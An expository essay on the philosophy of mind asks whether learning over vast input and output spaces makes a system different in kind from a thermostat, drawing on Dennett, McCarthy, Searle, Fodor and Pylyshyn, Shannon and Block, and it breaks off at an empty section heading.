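# Does learning over vast input and output spaces make a system different in kind from a hand-coded controller?

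## The question and its terms

A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches a boiler on or off. It is a hand-coded controller because an engineer wrote that rule. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Nobody specifies which features of a photograph or a sentence matter. Training produces internal states that carry information about such features and help to produce the outputs, and researchers call these states learned representations. Networks of this kind now play games from raw pixels and hold conversations in text.

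Philosophers have long asked whether a machine could literally believe something, understand something or act as an agent. Learned systems have given this question a new form. Some people hold that a system which has learned to cope with an enormous variety of inputs and outputs is different in kind from a thermostat, and that it really has beliefs, understanding or agency. Others hold that it differs from a thermostat only in scale, and that describing it in these terms is just a convenient way of speaking.

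### The argument and the plain objection

Laid out in steps, the case for a difference in kind runs like this:

1. A system that learns its own representations from raw input can take in and produce far more combinations than anyone could list.
2. Coping with spaces that large takes an internal organisation that simple hand-written rules lack.
3. A system with that organisation has a different status: it literally has beliefs, understanding or agency.

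The obvious objection is that a larger rule-follower is still a rule-follower. Once training stops, the computer gets from input to output by multiplying and adding, and doing more arithmetic doesn't change the kind of process it is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks size alone makes the difference, but it doesn't settle the question, because "rule" can mean two things. A thermostat's designer wrote down what to do when the room is cold, whereas a network's designers wrote the arithmetic and the training procedure but no rule linking a particular photograph to its label. And if following laws at the lowest level were enough to rule out belief, people would have no beliefs either, since neurons obey physical laws. The objection therefore doesn't refute the conclusion, but the conclusion still needs an account of what the organisation in premise 2 is and why having it should amount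 to believing or understanding anything.

A defence of premise 2 predates today's networks. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) pointed out that when designers add ten per cent more inputs to a system, or ten per cent more words for it to recognise, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude, until the program overwhelms the fastest machines. Yet the brain, which is finite, compact and quick, picks up new vocabularies and theories almost without limit. Dennett inferred that it must use "generative, indefinitely extensible principles of representation". He acknowledged that human language was the only model anyone had of such principles, and that the argument for something language-like in the brain amounted to asking what else it could be.

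Premise 3 groups together belief, understanding and agency, but a system could have one of these without another. A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way, can be wrong, and combines with aims to guide behaviour. Understanding is a grasp of what a sentence or situation means that is good enough to carry over into new cases. Agency is the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. A machine that only answers questions might be a candidate for understanding even though it pursues no goal, while a thermostat has a goal in a loose sense without understanding anything.

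Much of the disagreement about agency is over its definition, and nobody cited here disputes how a thermostat works. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in artificial intelligence count thermostats as agents, but it reserves the word for systems that can model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and pick the one that best serves their goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum standard for agency and says a thermostat fails it because the device compares the temperature with a setpoint and never weighs what the situation calls for.

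### Counting inputs, outputs and functions

The premises also conflate size, learning and generativity, which is the capacity to handle and produce indefinitely many new combinations from finite parts and rules. Any of these can occur without the others. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation. Such a machine has size alone. A thermostat that adjusts its setting to a household's habits learns on a tiny scale. Two lines of grammar can generate infinitely many phrases without any learning.

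Size is the easiest term to define. A system's input space, *I*, is the set of all inputs it can receive, and its output space, *O*, is the set of all outputs it can give. A complete rule, or function, assigns one output to every input. There are |*O*| choices of output for each of the |*I*| inputs, so the number of possible functions is |*O*|^|*I*|. A thermostat that registers only "cold" or "warm" and can only turn the boiler on or off has 2² = 4 possible functions: heat when cold (the one the designer picks), heat when warm, heat always, and heat never.

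A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 50,000^1,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens. That is about 10^4,699, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even if the system replies with a single token, the number of possible functions from texts to replies is 50,000 raised to the power of 10^4,699, a number with more than 10^4,699 digits.

Even a simple device can have such large numbers of possible functions. If the thermostat has an ordinary digital sensor with 1,024 distinct readings, the number of functions from readings to "on" or "off" rises from 4 to 2^1,024, about 10^308. That is no reason to think better of the thermostat, because the formula counts the rules its designer could have chosen, and the device still follows one of them.

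The nominal size of a space is the number of combinations its format allows, and its effective size is the number that can occur and make a difference to behaviour. At a fixed setting, the 1,024 readings fall into two groups, those below the setting and those above it, so the effective size is still two. A program that accepts any text of 1,000 tokens and always prints "yes" has a nominal input space of 10^4,699 and an effective one of 1.

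For language, the number of possible word strings is far larger than the number of actual sentences, but the number of sentences is still very large. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, which is around 4 × 10^17. Reading them all at one per second would take well over a hundred million lifetimes. A 50,000-word vocabulary allows about 10^94 twenty-word strings, so on Miller's estimate roughly one string in 10^76 is a sentence. The effective number of inputs is somewhat higher, because people also write broken sentences and get sensible replies.

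Premise 1 therefore needs revision. Learning does not change the nominal size of an input or output space. A hand-coded program attached to the same camera or keyboard receives the same inputs as a network. At most, learning increases the number of differences among those inputs that the system uses, and this can only be found by testing the system because the input format doesn't show it.

### Finite means

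In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, the linguist Chomsky took the classic statement of generativity from Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote in 1836 that a language "makes infinite use of finite means". Recursion makes this possible by letting a rule apply to its own results. Suppose a noun phrase is either "the rat" or "the cat that chased" followed by a noun phrase. Applying the second option to "the rat" gives "the cat that chased the rat". Applying it again gives "the cat that chased the cat that chased the rat", and this can continue without end. A generative grammar, in Chomsky's sense, is an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each of an infinite range of sentences. It describes what a speaker knows but doesn't specify how the speaker produces a particular sentence.

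In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple linked units, the ancestors of today's deep networks. They tested a system's machinery by whether it could be productive. A mind can in principle entertain indefinitely many thoughts with finite resources, so they reasoned that it must build complex representations out of parts. Taking this idealisation of unlimited capacity seriously, they wrote, excludes "inappropriate tricks (such as storing all the pairs that define a function)". They also argued that a network could not be productive, because adding units to give it more memory alters its connections and so changes the machine. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can be given more tape without changing its program.

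David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, rejected this idealisation. They observed that people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is recursive and only three clauses deep. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow sentences like those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which are also recursive and have even more clauses. In their view, the hard sentences overload memory but leave the underlying knowledge intact, much as a person who fails at long multiplication in their head may succeed with pencil and paper. But they conceded that nobody could settle the matter in advance, and they based their case mainly on another property, which requires no appeal to infinity.

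Systematicity means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but fails to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily understand one and not the other, because one can memorise any page without the rest. We would expect the connection between the two sentences if sentences have parts and the same parts can fill different places. Vocabulary is like a phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

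Systematicity is the more useful of the two for judging actual machines. Every actual machine is finite, and no experiment can show an unbounded capacity, whereas a pair of sentences is enough to begin testing for systematicity. In the original argument, Fodor and Pylyshyn took generativity as evidence that the mind is *not* a network, except perhaps as the hardware on which a symbol system runs. In the three-premise argument, generativity instead counts in favour of networks.

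### Descartes's machine

René Descartes gave a forerunner of the three-premise argument in Part V of his *Discourse on Method* (1637), but drew the opposite conclusion about machines. He allowed that someone could build a machine that utters words, even words that fit what is done to it, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But he held that it would never arrange words in varied ways to suit whatever anyone said in its presence. He explained why in a second test, which concerns action in general. Reason is an instrument that serves on every occasion, while a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action, so no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with all the occurrences of life. He did not count excellence in one task as a counterexample, since a clock keeps better time than any person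 and nobody thinks it has a mind. He concluded that the human soul could not arise from matter.

His counting is sound, as the figures for text confirm, but he wrongly assumes that each response needs its own arrangement. That is true of a lookup table, which stores an output for every input and retrieves it. Nobody could explain how one arrangement could produce indefinitely many responses until the theory of computation was developed in the twentieth century. Chomsky (2017), in *The Galilean Challenge*, credits Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Emil Post and Alan Turing with showing how a finite object like the brain could generate an infinite variety of expressions. Their work lets us reverse the inference. If a machine does answer whatever people say to it, it cannot be using a separate arrangement for each response, and we can ask what it uses instead.

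Part of Descartes's point still holds, because he asked for replies that are apt as well as varied. The cat-and-rat grammar produces endlessly varied sentences, but they are not apt replies to anything. Chomsky makes the same distinction when he writes that linguists have made considerable progress on the system that generates expressions, while its free creative use remains a mystery.

### Four meanings of "qualitatively different"

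People who say that a trained network differs in kind from a thermostat may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A difference in kind may mean a sharp threshold, as when water freezes. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the best-known account of how differences of quantity become differences of quality, but it supports this reading less than its title suggests. Phase transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Three, four or ten particles circling each other do not define a shape, and a real nucleus, which has somewhat more, only approaches the behaviour of a large body. A network also has finitely many units. Anyone who claims a threshold for belief has to name the quantity and give at least a rough value for it, and the counts of inputs and functions provide neither.

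A more modest claim, closest to Anderson's own, is that a difference of degree can become so great that it calls for a new kind of explanation. His example is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 3 × 10^10 times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. In theory phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, must also invert, but nobody has observed it doing so at a measurable rate. By the time we reach sugar, with about forty atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect inversion, and left-handed and right-handed molecules are different things. The same laws hold for the whole series, but one cannot expect to start from them and work out what large collections will do. Anderson doubted, however, that the physics offered a useful parallel for complex biological and cultural cases.

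Dennett took a similar view of minds. He held that a thermostat and a person differ in degree, but so greatly that understanding the inside of one tells you very little about the inside of the other. *Agents and Devices* (2018) makes the idea concrete by describing a thermostat both as a device ("if it is colder than the setting, heat") and as an agent ("keep the room near the setting"). These two descriptions are about equally simple. For the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the agent description, "it wants to win", is very short.

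But a short description of a system may not be literally true. Forecasters explain storms by fronts and pressure systems, which nobody would find by following single molecules, and no one concludes that storms have beliefs. Dennett argues that being a believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. Readers who accept this thesis can conclude that a system explained in this new way also has a new status as a believer, while those who reject it have only a convenient way of describing the system.

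Systems can also differ in internal organisation. Two systems may give the same answers although one looks them up and the other works them out from reusable parts. This is the difference claimed in premise 2. It need not depend on size, since a small system can work answers out from reusable parts and a vast one can fail to. Testing for it requires looking inside the system, or at least trying it on cases that a lookup table would be unlikely to contain.

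Finally, the difference may lie in a system's history. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency and finds that trained systems meet them because they have learned to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. However, he distinguishes supervised learning, in which the training examples state the correct output, from reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the results of the system's outputs. Butlin calls only systems trained by reinforcement learning agents, because only that kind of learning is sensitive to what an output is good for.

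A learned system's history does not always count in its favour, though. The test for agency in *Discovering Agents* (2022) is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions came to have different consequences. A thermostat fails because it would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are in the same position as the thermostat, because they would adopt a new policy only after retraining. Judging a machine by its origins can also lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by its organisation. If an engineer typed in weights at random and they happened to match those of a trained network exactly, the two networks would have identical internal states and outputs, but only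 the trained one would have learned anything.

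## A thermostat, and what changes when it can sense and do more

### Three beliefs and a goal

We can understand a thermostat without the word "belief", which made it a good test case for the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wanted to show what ascribing a belief involves. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed three beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. It can believe "The room is too cold" without understanding the concept of "too cold", because the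 structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

McCarthy called ascribing a belief to a machine legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He judged whole sets of beliefs. A good set changes sensibly as information comes in, is fairly consistent, includes the obvious consequences of the beliefs in it, and explains the machine's behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. It also contains no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, so a stone has none. The thermostat meets most of these conditions, though it does no reasoning. McCarthy didn't think complexity was the main issue, because a car is more complex than a thermostat but it is hard to find beliefs to ascribe to it.

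McCarthy took a practical example from his own heating system. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed they were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Instead, a valve had stuck, so a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't". Mental vocabulary makes a useful distinction between false information and failed action, but "faulty sensor" and "faulty valve" make it just as well. McCarthy admitted that the intellectual benefit was modest and that he chose thermostats partly to provoke.

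### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied that on McCarthy's view a thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", has beliefs in exactly the sense that we, our spouses and our children do. He argued that a theory of mind has to distinguish minds from everything else, and that a theory which attributes beliefs to thermostats fails to do so. Searle accepted that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, but he considered this a metaphor that comes naturally to us because tools serve our purposes. He held that whether something has a mind must be a fact about the thing itself, because otherwise an observer could decide that hurricanes have minds and people don't. In *Can Computers Think?* he later called McCarthy's remark his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers.

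In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy protested that he had never said all machines have beliefs. He excluded telephones, light switches and calculators because nobody's knowledge of them is best expressed by ascribing beliefs to them. Knowledge of a thermostat sometimes is best expressed that way. For example, an adult can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly predict that the furnace will go off. McCarthy compared including thermostats in a theory of belief to including 0 and 1 in the number system, even though nobody needs numbers to deal with an empty set or a single object.

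That comparison supports less than McCarthy wanted. The number of apples in an empty box is zero, but the box still contains no apples. A formal theory of belief might likewise cover thermostats as a limiting case without implying that they believe anything. If the thermostat corresponds to 1 instead, McCarthy needs a reason for putting it there other than the convenience of the theory.

Searle's main argument in the same paper was about understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English for matching one set of symbols to another by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either,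 because the computer has nothing that he didn't have in the room.

One standard reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. McCarthy compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't know Chinese, but McCarthy argued that the process might, if it met the other conditions for understanding. Searle thought this assumed what it was meant to prove. He said the same reasoning would imply that his stomach understands things, since one can describe it as processing information too.

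Searle's Chinese room is in effect a hand-coded controller with an enormous input and output space. If Searle is right, enlarging a thermostat will never make it understand anything. SIUE's *Searle*, a university lecture outline, gives the reason behind a later version of the argument, which is that the same system of symbols can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, so the symbols and their rules can't fix what any symbol means. Dennett addresses this point in his discussion of the thermostat, where he argues that fewer interpretations work as a system gains more connections to the world.

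### The same box on a water tank

Dennett first credited the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removed most of their content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so we can say only that it can "believe" that some A is too F or too G, and that if it "wants" A to be more F it should do K. Its state is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected it to that boiler. With a different sensor and a different switch, the same control box would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

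Next he imagined adding connections. The device gets an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It is also given some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It can now choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. A state that once did nothing except close a switch now follows from several kinds of evidence and serves as a premise for several kinds of action.

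This enriched device would make a poor train controller. To interpret its states as being about speed, we would have to find things on the railway that corresponded to shivering occupants, Winnipeg in December and a fuel dealer, and that were related to one another in the right way. In Dennett's formal terms, each addition shrinks the class of models that satisfy the system's internal states equally well, until in practice, though never in principle, only one interpretation is left. The surroundings also constrain the device's states. The enriched device would detect a move from a room to a tank and go into a different state, while the simple box would stay the same.

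Dennett illustrated the words "never in principle" with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is like Earth except for something we cannot detect, such as the chemical composition of what its people call water. If someone swapped you with your twin, you would notice nothing, just as the control box cannot detect whether it is regulating heat or water. Yet your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your own cellar, not its duplicate. A system's internal organisation narrows the possible interpretations of its states, and its actual connection to the world determines which of the remaining ones is correct. Searle's premise about symbols is therefore strictly true, but it is a weaker objection to a system whose states have only one practicable interpretation and a causal link to the things they are supposed to represent.

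A defender of the Chinese room can reply that adding an eye changes nothing, since its signals would reach the man inside as more symbols he can't read. This is true of the man, but Searle and McCarthy already disagreed about whether it is true of the larger system, and Dennett's argument doesn't settle that question. Dennett's argument does show that the larger system has a relation to shivering people and fuel dealers that the rule book alone lacks.

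Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents its world. The thermostat has a minimal representation, household robots would have more demanding ones, and people have the most demanding.

The series bears on the three-premise argument in two ways. First, an engineer could in principle design every step by hand, so the series doesn't depend on learning, although Dretske would object that states acquire their role in behaviour through learning. Second, interpretations are ruled out because many different kinds of evidence and action have to fit together, not simply because there are many inputs. A thermostat with 1,024 temperature readings can regulate a tank as easily as one with two.

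Fitting them together takes a lot of work because, as Dennett remarked, ten per cent more inputs multiply a system's complexity. If a device has 100 yes-or-no sensors, adding ten more multiplies the number of possible combinations by 2^10, or 1,024. A designer who dealt with each combination separately would have about a thousand times as much to do. The designer could avoid most of that work by building a general-purpose visual system and letting its results combine with whatever else the device had registered. Dennett's generative principles were meant to explain how brains avoid it, though he noted that every proposed model of a language-like code in the head had run into the same explosion of combinations in some form.

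### How much text fixes a cipher

Dennett credited McCarthy with an analogy that helps explain the shrinking class of interpretations. Someone solving a cryptogram guesses at a cipher that would turn it into a plausible message. The solver never proves the solution is unique, but McCarthy observed that people almost never find two different solutions unless the text is very short. He likewise expected that a system of practical interest would rarely have two good but radically different sets of beliefs.

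In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how short is too short. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout the text, so there are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. Picking out one of them takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits of information. If all letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, which leaves a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter. This redundancy lets the solver reject wrong keys, because most of them turn the text into gibberish. After *n* letters, the expected number of wrong keys that still give something like English is roughly

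2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*).

At 20 letters this comes to about 20 million keys, although many of them give the same reading because they differ only in letters the text doesn't contain. The number falls to about one at 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or 28 letters, which Shannon called the unicity distance. At 40 letters it is about one trillionth. By then a sensible reading is very unlikely to be an accident, even if the solver had no independent evidence that the text contained a message.

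The analogy explains how a varied enough record can rule out rival interpretations without anyone looking inside the system. Length alone is not enough, because a million repetitions of one letter would reveal at most one entry in the key. Similarly, a thermostat that runs for a century produces a long record, but every entry would suit a water tank just as well. Dennett's enrichment gives the device more kinds of things to register and do, which running it for longer would not.

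We also can't calculate a unicity distance for belief, because Shannon's formula needs a definite set of keys and a measure of how predictable the language is. McCarthy's criteria for a good set of beliefs supply neither, and he thought they should stay rather vague. The more serious difference is that someone solving a cryptogram tries to recover what its sender meant, while the dispute about a machine is over whether it means anything at all.

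### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

Where Shannon's formula assumes a message, *Agents and Devices* gives a method for comparing two kinds of description of the same behaviour. The status at issue is agency. A device description specifies directly which output follows each history of inputs and outputs. An agent description specifies a goal, in the form of a function that scores outcomes, and derives the outputs by working out which actions would score best. Each kind of description gives a probability to the behaviour that an observer has actually seen: *M*_d is the average probability over all the devices under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and *M*_g is the same average for the agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

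P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

The experiments used a small grid with walls, four coloured balloons and a triangle that could move up, down, left or right. In the device model, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, which allow 4^24 different rules, or about 3 × 10^14. In the agent model, the triangle had one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Both models allowed for occasional lapses. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths and compared how well the two models explained them. Each cost in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the path, so lower is better and a gap of 7 means odds of roughly 1,000 to 1.

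| Path of the triangle | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of the shortest 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

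A rule for turning at walls explains the wall-following triangle's path far better than saying that it "wants to avoid walls". The clumsy route to the blue balloon counted as an agent's because a system without a purpose would be unlikely to reach a balloon in such a difficult place. The path with a change of target favoured the agent model only once that model allowed for changes of mind. Without them, its cost was 92.1, worse than the device model's. The random path shows a limit of the method. Neither description fits, but the observer has to choose one, and settles on "device" with a probability of 92 per cent.

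These formulas also show how a larger mapping could shift the odds. In a situation that the triangle has not met before, the device model assigns equal probability to all four moves, which adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to its description length. Suppose the triangle met a new situation at each of 25 steps and always made the best move towards its balloon. The device model's description length would be 25 × 1.4, or about 35. The agent model's would be less than 5, made up of a single ln 4 for picking out one of four goals and ln 26, or about 3.3, for not knowing in advance how reliable the triangle is. The odds in favour of the agent would then be around 10 trillion to one, because an entry-by-entry description of the mapping grows with each new situation while a description of the goal stays nearly the same length.

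This result depends on which device descriptions the observer allows. The device model in the grid experiments learns about each situation separately, so it does badly in a varied world. A more general class of devices would include programs that calculate the best route to a balloon. The paper acknowledges that if the observer admits every computable device and ignores running time, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length, that of a program that interprets goals. It suggests also penalizing devices for the time they take to compute their outputs, which weakens this equivalence, and it calls the resulting probability subjective. In the grid experiments, the agent model has a correct map of the grid, so a false belief never arises. The odds therefore don't show whether a system represents its world, even if they show something about whether it pursues goals.

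### When talk of belief earns its place

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked why anyone should explain behaviour by thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He answered that the mental explanation can group together episodes that have nothing else in common. His "unity condition" permits us to use such concepts only when they group episodes in this way. The condition doesn't depend on how an observer weighs descriptions.

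A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is no reason to say that the creature wants food or thinks it has found some. Another animal might stalk, dig, wait or climb in response to different sights, sounds and smells. On each occasion it could do something to get food, and its movement was a way of getting it. If we leave food-getting out of the description, this pattern disappears. Bennett allowed for error by adding that the animal may also act in surroundings that merely resemble ones where food is available, as when it snaps at a fly-sized bit of bark.

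The simple thermostat fails this test because one mechanical rule covers everything it does. Bennett's condition is about the varied behaviour of one creature, so the thermostat isn't helped by McCarthy's observation that, across all possible thermostats, beliefs stay more constant than the mechanisms for measuring temperature. A plain statement of the switching rule unites those different devices equally well. Dennett's enriched thermostat is a far better candidate. A low reading, a shivering child, a spoken complaint and a date in December have no physical feature in common, and neither do lighting a boiler, ordering fuel and checking a draughty window. The inputs belong together because each is evidence that the room is or will be cold, and the actions belong together because each helps to keep it warm.

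An engineer might object that the enriched device must contain some internal state, perhaps a single number in its memory, which all the evidence changes and all the actions depend on, and that this state would explain the whole pattern mechanically. But if a mechanical explanation disqualified the device, a complete neuroscience would disqualify people too. It is better to apply the condition as Bennett applied it to the tentacles, by asking whether a single kind of stimulus leads to a single kind of movement. On this reading, an internal state that connects many kinds of evidence to many kinds of action is a plausible candidate for a belief in such a machine.

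Searle would say that all of this is only a convenient way of describing the device. Dennett answered the charge that his view makes belief depend on the observer by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. If they failed to see that countless other movements would also have counted as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, with the same effect on the market, they would have missed a real pattern. Anyone may choose whether to look for such a pattern, but whether they would succeed is an objective matter. A lectern doesn't qualify as a believer just because we can say that it wants to stay where it is, since we already knew that it would stay there.

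This defence shows that the patterns are real, but it doesn't show that every such pattern amounts to belief. Dennett described an electrician who worked out how to protect a water pump by assuming that lightning "wants" the best path to the ground and sometimes gets "tricked" into taking a worse one. The prediction is sound, but almost nobody concludes that lightning has desires. Dennett declined to sort the true believers from the useful fictions in advance, and relied on what rich behaviour requires of a system's internal workings. But he also held that a pattern in behaviour doesn't establish a matching pattern in the brain. Someone who thinks that a belief must be a particular internal state, one that stands for something and guides action, will therefore want evidence from inside the machine, since even a lookup table could pass for a believer if judged only by its behaviour.

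### Magnets, scale and blurred boundaries

Much of the resistance to machine understanding comes from picturing Searle's man with a rule book and finding it absurd that anything there could understand Chinese. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with a parody called the luminous room. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down, which produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so an onlooker concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The onlooker is wrong because the man's hand moves only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates more than 400 trillion times a second, so the waves he makes are far too low in frequency and too weak for anyone to see.

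To judge the Chinese room, we also have to judge a process at a speed and scale we cannot picture. A language network with 50 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A man who did one per second would need more than 3,000 years per token, and nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a process could amount to.

The parody also gives little support to the idea that understanding appears once a system is big enough. A million people waving magnets would still produce no visible light, because visibility depends on the waves' frequency, not on the number of magnets. Physicists know this from their theory of light, and nobody has a comparable theory of understanding. A defender of Searle can add that slow electromagnetic waves are already the same kind of thing as light, while it is disputed whether symbol manipulation is the same kind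 of thing as understanding. The luminous room shows only that how absurd it seems for Searle's room to understand is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Even if, as Dennett claims, no single addition turns the thermostat into a believer, the finished system can still differ in important ways from the one we started with. Day differs from night even though no single second turns one into the other. A gradual series also doesn't imply that the original thermostat already has a little bit of belief. Bennett accepted that his condition is a matter of degree but observed that things can still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". Searle, who disagrees with Dennett on almost everything else about this subject, says much the same about understanding. He understands English well, French less well and German less still, but he understands no Chinese at all, and his adding machine understands nothing.

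In a gradual series, some cases in the middle are hard to classify. One example is a household thermostat that also reads a motion sensor and a weather forecast, and learns when the family gets up. It receives several kinds of evidence that someone will soon want heat, but can do little except switch the boiler on or off. It meets Bennett's condition for inputs but barely meets it for outputs. People could reasonably disagree about whether to call any of its states a belief, but that would give us no reason to change our minds about an old dial thermostat or about people.

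## A machine that stores every answer

A thermostat with a motion sensor is hard to classify partly because it can do so little. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that could hold an hour's conversation on any subject, but he found it easy to classify as completely unintelligent. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else, so intelligence in his sense is close to understanding.

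Block was arguing against one interpretation of the Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA used about two hundred lines of code to pick out key words and turn people's remarks back into questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore strengthened the test before attacking it. His version removed the judge and defined intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then described a machine that meets this definition.

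### Sensible strings

English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type within an hour. Most are rubbish, but some read as a conversation in which the second speaker always says something reasonable. Block called these sensible strings. He imagined a large, well-funded team of programmers listing them all, using their own judgement about what is sensible. A nonsensical reply would count as sensible if the first speaker had just asked for nonsense. To make the replies convincing, the team could imagine throughout how one particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

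The team records the strings on tape and adds a simple search mechanism. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on for an hour. Because the machine matches the whole conversation so far, not just the latest remark, it can correctly answer "What did I ask you first?" In a smaller version, the team stores a branching tree with one reply for each thing the judge could say at each point. Both versions are lookup tables that take the conversation so far as input.

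Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and stored it as a reply to the remarks that prompted it. He compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is intelligent. In a note, Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind.

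On this view, which Block called psychologism, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because they produce that behaviour differently. Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles from ours could still be intelligent. So could a machine whose makers had equipped it to learn and solve problems, and its intelligence would then be its own rather than theirs. Block said the table's processing lacked the necessary "richness", and admitted he wished he could say more about what that is.

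Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea to Shannon and McCarthy. They remarked in 1956 that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses to all possible stimuli would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without fitting our usual concept of it. They thought a definition of thinking should include how a machine arrives at its responses.

If Block is right, premise 2 of the argument for a difference in kind is false as a matter of logic, because his machine handles a vast space of inputs and outputs by following a rule a child could learn.

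### The size of the table

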